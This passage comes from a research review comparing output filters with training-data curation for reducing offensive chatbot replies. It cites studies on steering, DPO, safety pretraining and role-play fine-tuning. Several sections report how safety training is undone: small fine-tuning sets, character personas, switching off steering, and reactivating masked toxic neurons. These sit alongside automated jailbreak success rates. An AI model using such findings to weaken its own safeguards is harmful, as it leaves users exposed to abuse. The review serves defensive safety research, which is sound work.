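The steering results are less clear than they first appear, because steering at the same nominal strength did more damage to the model trained with 4chan text. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. If the toxicity direction were simply less entangled in the 4chan model, steering should have done less damage there. The same setting may shift the 4chan model's activations further, so it is fairer to compare results at a similar loss.

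On that basis, weak steering of the toxic model beats medium steering of the clean one, with lower toxicity on both tests and a lower loss. At higher strengths, the advantage depends on the test. Medium steering of the toxic model and strong steering of the clean one have similar losses (2.85 and 2.88), but the toxic model does much better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen statements, which may have given the steering an advantage on that test.

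They also report that the toxic model resisted attacks better than the clean one. When both were strongly steered, an automated search for prompts that draw out harmful answers succeeded 38.5% of the time against the toxic model and 46% against the clean one. With 200 prompts, the difference is 15 successes, which could easily be due to chance.

The most obvious reason for caution about the general claim is the size of the models tested. The Olmo models trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what Beam received. A larger model has more dimensions and trains on more examples of everything, including toxic text that slips through a filter. It might form a clear concept of toxicity without added toxic data, and adding more would then only do harm. Or it might benefit just as much as the smaller models. A test with one size of model cannot show which is true.

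Using a single forum is another weakness. 4chan's politics board has its own slang, topics and format, so the model may have learned a direction for "sounds like 4chan" as well as one for toxicity. Steering away from the 4chan direction would remove 4chan-style abuse very effectively but might do less about a condescending remark in standard English. Training on abuse from several sources, and testing on a kind left out of training, would show how much this matters.

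The clean model is also an unusual point of comparison. Li and colleagues chose C4 because its makers had already filtered it, whereas ordinary web text contains a lot of abuse. In the less filtered version of C4 that Longpre and colleagues used, Perspective scored 24% of pages above 0.5. Adding 4chan posts to a very clean corpus may simply have the same benefit as cleaning it less thoroughly. If so, the result is a good argument against strict filtering but a weak one for collecting hate speech.

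The toxic model is safer only while the steering works. If the steering fails, or someone downloads the model and switches the steering off, the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts is 46 instead of 31. A company that controls its own servers may accept this risk, but the clean version seems the better choice for an open-weight model.

Two papers from 2026 study the steering half of this approach, but neither varies the pretraining data. *GAPS* reports that steering only when the preceding text is toxic damages a model's abilities less than steering all the time. Its method also selects which dimensions to change. Steering only after toxic text could be more practical for a chatbot, since most of its conversations are harmless.

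*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) shows that steering needs little data. It uses 356 very toxic sentences and 379 harmless ones, which need not be related to each other. Its fine-tuning data must instead pair toxic openings with harmless continuations, because the model has to learn how to respond well to provocation.

### Removing knowledge and removing manners

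Filtering has worked much better against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed subject, they scored close to chance when they had to judge each answer option separately.

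The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens about the removed subject. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred. But filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information in the prompt.

The results for toxicity are different. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. A prompt containing examples of bad behaviour could also still make them misbehave.

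O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies between knowledge and propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A dangerous scientific answer needs exact facts, which a model cannot work out from general knowledge.
2. Those facts come from a small part of the training text, so a filter can find and remove most of them.
3. An attacker then has to supply the facts again, which takes specialised data and a lot of training.
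4. An insult needs only ordinary words and some idea of what hurts people, and a model learns both from harmless text.
5. A model trained on clean text therefore still has what it needs to be rude, and a few examples are enough to bring it out.

Experiments support the first three steps well. On the third, O'Brien and colleagues note that the public dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. The last two steps fit Gehman and colleagues' finding that the cleaner GPT-2 still produced toxic text when given toxic openings. But O'Brien and colleagues present the explanation as speculation, and the models they compared differed in size and training as well as in what the filters removed. A better test would remove both kinds of text from the same model's training data and then try equally hard to restore each.

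Rathi and Radford also tested how filtering affects a model's knowledge. They removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

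They also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows nothing about. After the same refusal training, the model with hidden tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. This looks like the opposite of what Longpre and colleagues found for toxicity, where models that had seen less toxic text were worse at spotting it.

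Rathi and Radford attribute the contrast to what the model has to recognise. Medical terms look unfamiliar to a model that has never learned them, so it can recognise medical text by that unfamiliarity alone. A toxic sentence mostly uses words the model knows from harmless text, and only their combination is toxic. Their results support this explanation. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.

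Some offensive output depends on specific knowledge. A model that was never trained on an obscure slur or a coded antisemitic phrase cannot produce it unprompted. Filtering the training data may therefore work quite well against the specialised vocabulary of hate groups, though the model would then fail to understand a user who uses it. Filtering should work much less well against plain contempt such as "you are a bad person", which contains only common words.

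Some age-inappropriate content is knowledge too, but so common that a filter could hardly remove it. The truth about Santa Claus appears in novels, news stories, advice for parents and many jokes. Even if a developer deleted every explicit statement of it, a capable model could probably infer it from the remaining text. The same model may also have to help a parent decide how to tell a child.

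## How can the model itself be taught to answer safely?

Deleting hostile exchanges from the training data leaves a model with no examples of how to answer hostility. Developers can instead keep these exchanges and change what the model learns from them, for example by rewriting the reply or labelling it as unsafe. The aim is baked-in safety, meaning that the model learns to reply safely without needing a filter when it runs.

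### Rewriting the reply

Xu and colleagues' baked-in method for BlenderBot uses a safety classifier only during training. The classifier checks the last message in each training exchange and the reply the model would learn. If it flags either, the developer keeps the message but replaces the reply with a change of subject. The model then trains on the altered data in the usual way.

In one exchange from their data, someone swears and calls a man ugly, and the other person answers "So are you!" A developer can treat this exchange in three ways.

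| Treatment | Message the model reads | Reply the model learns | Lesson for the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | The insult | "So are you!" | Answer an insult with an insult |
| Deleted | None | None | None |
| Rewritten | The insult | A suggestion to talk about paddleboarding | Answer an insult by moving on |

A model trained on data with the offensive exchanges deleted has no examples of how to answer an insult, so it may copy the user's. It would receive many insults in practice. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another person.

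The developer also has to decide how often the model trains on rewritten exchanges. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight of these exchanges from 0.1 to 1.5, the share of BlenderBot's replies to Reddit messages that changed the subject rose from 0.2% to 66.1%. In friendly conversations between crowdworkers, that share never exceeded 0.2%, so the model had learned to distinguish the two settings. But 66.1% is probably too high even for Reddit, since the classifier had flagged only about 30% of the Reddit exchanges in the pretraining data.

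The model also learns the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags harmless messages in African American English, the model learns to change the subject when people write that way. With an output filter, the developer could raise the threshold, but here the developer has to correct the data and retrain the model.

### Labels for safe and unsafe replies

With control labels, the developer keeps the original replies in the training data and labels each conversation according to whether a classifier rates the coming reply as safe or unsafe. The model learns what each kind of reply looks like, and when the chatbot is in use, the system always adds the "safe" label.

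Xu and colleagues tested this on a smaller, 400-million-parameter model. A classifier flagged 16.1% of the model's replies to Reddit messages when it was given no label, 6.1% when it was given the "safe" label and 74.4% when it was given the "unsafe" label. Style labels had similar effects, and the share flagged ranged from 3.8% for "calm" to 85.9% for "cruel".

The method did much less in two harder tests. When Xu and colleagues added safety labels to the full-sized BlenderBot only during fine-tuning, the share of flagged replies fell from 10.0% to 8.0%. In an adversarial test, human judges accepted 60.0% of the "calm" model's replies and 62.2% of those from the same model without a style label. Anyone who can change the label can also make the chatbot offensive most of the time, which is a serious drawback for an open-weight model.

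### Rewriting the pretraining corpus

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied both ideas to pretraining, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their method has six parts:

1. **Safety scoring.** GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages for harm from 0 to 5. The researchers used about 10,000 of these scores to train a small classifier. They ran it on the corpus alongside a general language model and kept the higher of the two scores.
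2. **Recontextualised text.** Another language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining what was harmful about them.
3. **Refusals.** Pages that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone asks for something harmful and the other person politely declines and explains why.
4. **Moral education.** A language model turned these conversations into articles about the ethics of the subject.
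5. **Harmfulness tags.** The researchers inserted a special warning token at random points in unsafe text, in 5% of positions.
6. **Tag-guided search.** While writing, the trained model considers several candidate wordings. For each one, the system calculates how likely the warning token is to come next. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and continues with the most fluent of the rest.

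One of the original pages showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with almost no explanation. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that racism led people to do terrible things. The model still learns the historical fact and also learns a suitable way to discuss it.

A control label prompts the model to give a safe reply, whereas with the tags, the search avoids unsafe replies by using the model's own prediction of the warning token. If four candidate wordings have probabilities of 0.30, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01 for that token, the search drops the first two, even if they are the most fluent.

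Maini and colleagues gave all their models similar instruction training, including examples of refusals. After this training, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with. The table shows how this rate changed as they added each kind of data.

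| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and recontextualised text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harmfulness tags | 8.4% |

Training on safe text alone made the model slightly worse than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model had never seen unsafe material and so had not learned how to respond to it. This is consistent with Gehman and colleagues' finding that cleaner data made GPT-2 less toxic, because a model can be less likely to write abuse unprompted but more likely to write it on request.

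Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for refusals, 10.2 for recontextualised text and 11.6 for tags. These figures do not support Maini and colleagues' claim that moral education produced the largest gain. The researchers added the data in a fixed order, so the figures do not measure how well each kind would work alone.

The tags worked much better when added during pretraining. Adding them only during instruction training resulted in an attack success rate of about 30%. The full method did not noticeably reduce general ability or increase over-refusal. But the tests cover fraud and malware as well as harassment and sexual content, so they are only indirect evidence about a chatbot that insults people.

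### When to introduce the altered text

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this material should be included from the start. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, introducing the altered text at the start or after 20% or 60% of training. Until then, the models received only safe text. Another model trained on safe text throughout. The table shows which starting point gave the safest results.

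| Test | Ordinary generation | Tag-guided search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Against automatically optimised attacks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. This supports Maini and colleagues' result, although the two teams share members and used the same data.

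Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language. Tag-guided search depends on a strong association between the warning token and unsafe text, so it benefits from more training. Both explanations are plausible but untested. A model that starts training on the altered text later also sees less of it, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues reply that more of this text did not consistently make models safer. Their error margins for attack success seem to come from sampling replies repeatedly, not from repeating the pretraining, so small differences between starting points may be due to chance.

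### Training on better and worse replies

Few companies that make speakers or toys can afford to pretrain a model. Preference training is much cheaper because it starts with a finished model. The developer collects pairs of replies to the same message, one better and one worse, and trains the model to favour the better one. In DPO, the version that Li and colleagues tested on models trained with 4chan posts, the loss for each pair is:

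−ln σ(β [ln(p(better) / p₀(better)) − ln(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives a reply, and p₀ is the probability it gave that reply before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the polite reply twice as likely and the rude reply half as likely, the bracket equals ln 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

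Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic and examined what had changed inside it. They created 24,576 pairs by having GPT-2 continue Wikipedia sentences, once normally and once while steered towards toxicity. On 1,199 openings chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, the model's average toxicity score from Perspective fell from 0.453 to 0.208. After training, it continued "You are such a piece of" with "work", followed by praise for that work.

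Each layer of GPT-2 contains thousands of small units called neurons, and each neuron has a key and a value. The better the model's current activations match a neuron's key, the more of that neuron's value the layer adds to them. Adding some of these values makes the model more likely to produce swear words or insults.

Lee and colleagues found that DPO had left these toxic values almost unchanged. Tiny changes across earlier layers had shifted the activations so that they matched the toxic neurons' keys less closely. The training had bypassed the mechanism that produces toxic text but had not removed it. When the researchers multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the model's toxicity returned to 0.458, and its ability to predict ordinary text did not get worse.

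### Whether the bypass explanation holds up

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation on GPT-2 and three newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their activity levels after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons explained the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it, but it reproduced 24% in GPT-2 and only 3% in Llama.

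The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. After DPO, roughly half of them pushed less towards toxicity and the others pushed more, with a net reduction. Lee and colleagues' account of the toxic neurons is therefore incomplete, especially for larger models. Yang and colleagues still agree with their broader conclusion that DPO only thinly masks the model's harmful abilities.

Some later work finds deeper changes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training, particularly from the preference stage onwards, reorganises the parameters behind harmful replies, even though people can still get around the safeguards easily. Results for DPO may not apply to every form of preference training, because *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six algorithms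 and finds that they alter a model's internal representations in different ways.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove the toxic representations themselves. A small classifier predicts from the model's activations for each token whether the token belongs to the toxic reply or the harmless one. The model learns to make the activations for the two replies indistinguishable while staying close to its original behaviour on harmless text.

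The researchers then fine-tuned the trained models again, on either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. The table shows average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model and method | Original model | After safety training | After 10 toxic examples | After 1,000 harmless examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 |
| GPT-2, erasure | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 |
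| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Gemma 2B, erasure | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 |

Erasure held up better than DPO in every case, but ten toxic examples still undid part of its effect. The harmless examples did little damage except to Gemma after DPO. But they were an easy test because they came from the same collection as the harmless replies used in the safety training. A company's own data would probably differ more from those replies.

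### Fine-tuning a safe model again

Companies that make talking devices often fine-tune a safety-trained model to play a character or know about a product. Xu and colleagues showed early on, using BlenderBot, that fine-tuning can weaken safety training. They pretrained a small version with rewritten replies, and a classifier flagged only 0.05% of its replies to Reddit messages. After they fine-tuned it on friendly conversations, the classifier flagged 13.2%. Adding enough changes of subject to the fine-tuning data reduced the figure to 0.2%.

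Larger models can lose their safety training just as easily. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had refused almost all harmful requests. After training on only 100 harmless examples, the attack success rate reached as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% in a similar test.

The fine-tuned model still produced an internal signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it in the last layers. Guo and colleagues argue that safety training mainly links the model's recognition of harm to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this link. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises related explanations, including evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

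Checking the fine-tuning data for suspicious examples may not prevent the problem. Guo and colleagues compared random examples with those that conflicted most and least with the safety training, and all three sets did similar damage. Methods that limit how sharply fine-tuning changes the model helped more with small amounts of data than with large amounts. A few safety examples could restore refusals, which fits the idea that the model could still identify harmful content.

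Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, studied the case closest to a talking toy. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to play 95 different characters. On average, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 98.5% to 74.8%. The drop was larger for villains, but friendly characters can also be unsafe. In one example, a model playing Po from *Kung Fu Panda* used his playful tone to justify harmful actions.

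Zhao and colleagues identify training examples that resemble unsafe behaviour more than they resemble the character, and train the model to stay close to its original replies on those examples. The next table shows average refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests for ten of the characters. It includes SafeInstr, an earlier method that mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeInstr | Zhao and colleagues' method |
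| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 82.7% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 87.8% | 95.2% |

With the new method, each model recovered more than half of its lost refusals and played the characters about as well. SafeInstr helped two of the models only slightly and made Gemma worse, so adding safety examples is less reliable than Guo and colleagues' result suggests.

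A company could avoid changing the model by describing the character in the system prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' test with Llama 3, this improved role-play only about a quarter as much as fine-tuning did, and they did not measure its effect on refusals. Whichever method it chooses, the company should test the finished character, because the supplier measured the model's safety before the character was added. The tests should cover rudeness as well as harmful requests, since most of the evidence on fine-tuning concerns refusals rather than how often a toy would insult a child.

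## Which works better, filtering the output or curating the data?

Output filters have done best in tests where people try to get a chatbot to say something offensive. Curating the training data adds no work while the chatbot runs, and its effect carries over to copies of the model. Few experiments have tested both on the same system, and the most direct comparison dates from 2020.

### The 2020 comparison

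Xu and colleagues gave several versions of BlenderBot the same 180 conversations, in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each version wrote the next reply, and three people judged it. The last column shows replies that the judges estimated more than half the population would consider unsafe.

| System | Acceptable replies | Unsafe to most people |
| --- | --- | --- |
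| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% | 12.2% |
| Baked-in safety, two fine-tuned versions | 75.6% and 78.3% | 7.8% and 9.4% |
| With a conversation filter from 2019 | 78.2% | 8.4% |
| With a newer safety filter | 87.2% | 3.3% |
| With a filter trained on adversarial conversations | 94.4% | 0.6% |
| With the adversarial filter and a topic filter | 96.6% | 0.6% |

The fairest comparison is between systems that used the same classifier in different ways. When Xu and colleagues used the newer safety classifier to filter output, the share of acceptable replies rose to 87.2%. When they used it only to rewrite the training examples, the share was 75.6%. A second classifier, trained partly on text that an earlier classifier had labelled, scored 83.9% as a filter and 78.3% when used to rewrite the training examples. With 180 conversations, filtering's 11.6-point lead with the first classifier is unlikely to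 be due to chance, but its 5.6-point lead with the second could be.

The filter's advantage probably comes from checking the finished reply. A baked-in model has to learn from examples when to change the subject, and a crowdworker can find a conversation unlike any in its training data.

Results for another baked-in model, which also learned from rewritten examples during pretraining, show how misleading an easier test can be. An automatic classifier flagged only 0.1% of the model's replies to ordinary Reddit messages, mainly because 97.2% of those replies changed the subject. In the adversarial test, people accepted only 68.3% of the model's replies.

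The 94.4% for the adversarial filter probably overstates its performance. The test conversations came from attacks on six systems, none of which used that filter, so nobody had looked for its weak points. The filter had also been trained on other conversations from the same exercise. The topic filter's further gain is four conversations out of 180, which could easily be chance.

The adversarial filter did very little harm to ordinary chat. It rarely changed the subject, and crowdworkers preferred the filtered chatbot in 47% of comparisons, not significantly different from an even split. Adding the topic filter raised the rate of subject changes from 0.3% to 4.8%.

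The filter worked when a user called old people gross. Unfiltered BlenderBot agreed, while the filtered version proposed talking about the musician Gary Numan. But the filter failed when a user asked the bot about its least favourite country, letting through a reply in which BlenderBot claimed to live in the United States and hate it there.

### Data cleaning in the same study

In a separate test, Xu and colleagues removed offensive text from the training data, using models with 400 million parameters instead of 2.7 billion. They cut either individual offensive exchanges or all posts by users who had more than 12% of their posts flagged. An automatic classifier then checked the models' replies to Reddit messages.

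| Pretraining data | Share of data kept | Flagged replies after pretraining | Flagged replies after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 100% | 15.9% | No figure |
| Offensive authors removed | 30% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Offensive utterances removed | 70% | 5.8% | 6.8% |

Removing authors discarded more than twice as much text as removing utterances, yet it left almost twice as many flagged replies. Xu and colleagues suspect this was because authors under the limit still occasionally posted toxic text.

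Fine-tuning on friendly conversations then eliminated the difference between the two methods. How much the cleaning still mattered after fine-tuning is unclear, because the results don't include a small model trained on the full data and then fine-tuned. The larger model allows a rough estimate. Fine-tuning alone cut its share of flagged replies from 19.3% to 10.0%. A proportional drop would have brought the small model to about 8.2%, in which case cleaning would have contributed less than two percentage points.

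The cleaned models were also left out of the human adversarial test, so they have no score to compare with the filter's 94.4%. The nearest substitute is DialoGPT, whose developers had removed offensive Reddit communities from its training data. People accepted 52.8% of its replies, or 61.7% when Xu and colleagues made it write longer ones. They accepted 57.2% of the replies from Xu and colleagues' own Reddit model, which had no safety measures. The models differ in other ways too, but these results give no sign that removing sources protects a chatbot against provocation.

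### Penalising the tokens that teach toxicity

Deleting text is a fairly weak form of curation. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tested a stronger one, which trains the model not to produce the tokens most responsible for its toxicity. It works in four steps:

1. Collect about 10,000 toxic examples and a set of harmless ones.
2. Estimate how much each token in the training data pushes the model towards the toxic examples and away from the harmless ones.
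3. Select the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training data.
4. Train the model to predict all the other tokens as usual, but penalise it for predicting the selected ones.

The estimate in step 2 is called an influence function. For each token, it is:

(g(toxic) − g(harmless)) · H⁻¹ g(token)

Each g is a gradient, a list of how much a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of some text. The matrix H corrects for training being more sensitive to some parameters than to others. A high score means learning the token would also make toxic text more likely.

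The training loss in step 4 is:

−Σ ln p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ ln p(selected tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gives each token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, as in the experiments, lowering a selected token's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the loss by 1.61.

Coalson and colleagues trained small models on a billion tokens of web text and compared this method with several others. Of those others, guided decoding is the closest to an output filter. A second model scores the possible next tokens while the chatbot writes, and the system makes the toxic ones less likely. The table gives results for a one-billion-parameter model. The first three columns of figures show the probability of toxicity over 25 continuations.

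| Method | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | All openings, different classifier | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.848 | 0.335 | 0.563 | 18.74 |
| Deleting documents with listed words | 0.637 | 0.260 | 0.455 | 18.48 |
| Deleting documents a classifier flagged | 0.513 | 0.201 | 0.410 | 18.58 |
| DPO | 0.692 | 0.174 | 0.406 | 19.14 |
| Guided decoding | 0.254 | 0.022 | 0.278 | No figure |
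| IF-Guide | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.230 | 22.22 |
| IF-Guide and guided decoding | 0.037 | 0.003 | No figure | No figure |

Guided decoding easily beat both kinds of deletion. Both kinds used the classifier Detoxify, which also produced the scores in the first two columns, so this was close to a best case for deletion. IF-Guide did better than guided decoding after toxic openings and slightly worse after harmless ones.

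IF-Guide's lead depends partly on the grader, because Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose the examples in step 1 and to score the output. IF-Guide made toxicity about nine times less likely over all openings when scored by Detoxify, but only 2.4 times less likely when scored by a classifier trained to detect implicit hate. It still beat every other single method on the implicit-hate classifier.

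IF-Guide also raised perplexity by 19%, so the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Deletion did not raise perplexity here because the researchers replaced the deleted documents with clean ones. IF-Guide seems to offer a better tradeoff when used to further train a finished model, where it cut the probability of toxicity by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3 and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%.

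The scoring takes a lot of computation. Scoring a billion tokens took 7.5 hours on one high-end chip, using a small model in place of the large one. At that rate, scoring the 23.8 trillion tokens used for Beam would take about 178,500 chip-hours. A large developer could afford this, but a toy company could not.

In a small adversarial test, an automated search added text to 100 openings to make the models produce highly toxic continuations. It succeeded for about 40% of openings with both the original model and the DPO model, and for about 22% with the IF-Guide model. The test did not include guided decoding or an output filter.

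### Rewriting beats deleting

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote hateful text instead of penalising it. They used one language model to make hateful statements polite while keeping as much of their meaning as possible, then fine-tuned other models on 640 of the rewritten statements. With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), this lowered the probability of toxicity from 0.59 to 0.16, compared with 0.45 for an older form of guided decoding and 0.46 for a steering method.

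Llama 2's perplexity rose from 7.46 to 18.42, compared with 10.57 for guided decoding, and its text became much more repetitive. With another model, Falcon, rewriting gave lower toxicity and perplexity than guided decoding. The two studies cannot be combined into one ranking because these models date from 2023 and the guided decoding differed from the version that Coalson and colleagues tested.

The clearest evidence against simply deleting toxic training examples comes from fine-tuning. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a company trains a chatbot on conversations that contain toxic replies and the company's classifier finds only some of them. In one experiment, 12,000 of 40,000 training examples were offensive. In another, 2,200 of 22,000 contained toxicity that depends on context, such as agreeing with a hateful message or ignoring signs that a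 user is at risk.

The researchers found toxic examples with Perspective or by asking a safety-trained Llama 2 model whether it was safe to continue the conversation. They then deleted the flagged examples or replaced their replies with a fixed apology. The full method, Optimus, also uses DPO to train the model to prefer the replacement to the original reply. The table shows how often the fine-tuned Llama 2 chatbot gave toxic replies to toxic messages.

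| Treatment of flagged examples | Offensive data, Perspective | Offensive data, Llama 2 | Context-dependent data, Perspective | Context-dependent data, Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left in | 50.8% | 50.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Deleted | 29.0% | 28.2% | 51.7% | 44.1% |
| Replaced | 1.9% | 0.9% | 13.7% | 6.5% |
| Replaced, then DPO | 0.8% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 3.0% |

With no toxic examples in the data, the rates were 8.8% in the first experiment and 13.1% in the second. Deletion never came close to those rates. Replacement did far better than deletion with the same classifiers, even though it also leaves in every toxic example the classifier misses. The replacements probably helped by showing the model how to answer a toxic message.

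The true rates are probably higher than the table shows, because the classifier that graded the replies detected only about 60% of toxic ones in its own tests. More natural replacement replies also protected less. With OpenAI's moderation service as the classifier, the rate for the offensive data was 7.3% when the replacements were fixed apologies and 27.5% when they were sympathetic replies written for each conversation. DPO reduced the 27.5% only to 15.4%.

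Cheruvu and colleagues say that Optimus tolerates a classifier that misses 85% of one kind of toxicity. This holds for biased opinions and for ignoring risk, where the overall toxic rate stayed at or below 13.6%. But when the classifier missed 85% of agreement with toxic messages, the rate was 46%. This exception is serious because agreement is one of the most common ways for a chatbot to offend.

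Curation matters most for a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, as Microsoft intended Tay to do. Cheruvu and colleagues simulated this with attackers who posed as ordinary users. After retraining on these conversations, a chatbot gave toxic replies to 54.8% of toxic messages and 13.8% of harmless ones. Filtering the new training data reduced these rates to 18.1% and 1.7%, and Optimus reduced both below 1%. An output filter could have blocked some of the toxic replies, but the model would have kept getting worse.

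### Tests on more recent models

The 2026 tests of leading commercial models compare filters with written instructions, not with data curation, probably because outside researchers cannot retrain these models from scratch.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested six models on tasks where the model acts through software tools. Adding a guardrail, a component that checks the model's actions, raised every model's score, with gains ranging from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. For all six models, the guardrail helped more than safety instructions in the system prompt. With Claude Opus 4.5, it fixed 30 of 151 failed tasks and had a false positive rate of 0.5%.

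*RAIL Guard* (2026) found that usefulness fell by 22.3% when a system intervened in text, while similar checks on tool use had no measurable effect on how many tasks the models completed. No one type of guardrail was best for every model. GPT-5.3 did better than GPT-5.2 on text (9.4% failures against 17.0%) but worse on tool use (16.8% unsafe actions against 8.0%). So results from agent tasks may not carry over to offensive speech.

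A small experiment in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) suggests combining a classifier filter with a safety prompt. The filter made attacks less successful and caused only a modest delay, and adding the prompt improved results on harmless requests.

### The trade-offs

This table compares a typical version of each method. Here, "altering fine-tuning data" means replacing offensive replies with safe ones, with or without preference training.

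| | Output filter | Removing text before pretraining | Altering fine-tuning data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of training | Low with a ready-made guard | High, because the model has to learn from the new corpus | Moderate |
| Cost in use | Extra computation for every message or reply checked | None | None |
| Delay | From almost none to the time needed to write the whole reply | None | None |
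| Speed of correction | Minutes for a word list, hours for a written policy | Months, until the next pretraining | Days, including new tests |
| Open-weight models | Anyone can leave the filter out | The effect stays, but a little toxic training can undo it | The effect stays, but even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Behaviour under provocation | Best in human tests | Weak | Better than no protection, usually worse than a good filter |
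| Loss of useful speech | Blocks harmless replies, and the company can reverse this | Makes the model worse at recognising offence and discussing some groups | Makes the model deflect messages that the classifier wrongly flagged |
| Auditability | The company can log every blocked reply and its score | Auditors can inspect the removed text but can hardly trace its effect on one reply | Auditors can inspect the examples but can hardly trace their effect on one reply |

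*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that a filter needs a separate pass through the guard model for each check. Curation takes more work at the start but none afterwards. For a small model, that initial work can be small. Once the replacement replies were ready, Optimus took 2.49 hours on two chips, compared with 1.22 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

The strongest practical argument for a filter is that it lets operators correct problems quickly. If a chatbot starts using a new slur, its operator can block the word within minutes. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) also describes external classifiers as modular and easy to update, but notes that fixed categories and limited labelled data leave gaps in what they catch.

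Curating the data has the advantage for open-weight models, because anyone can remove an output filter. Xu and colleagues add that sharing and running two models is more trouble than sharing and running one. Rathi and Radford favour shaping a model during pretraining because attackers can easily get around measures added later, but their evidence concerns medical knowledge, not offensive output.

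Filters are also easier to audit, though the advantage is smaller than it may seem. A log records which replies a filter blocked, but not the offensive ones it missed or the topics that the model never raises because of its training. Influence functions may eventually let auditors trace a reply to the training text behind it, but for now they provide only an estimate and require considerable computation.

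### Which method suits which product

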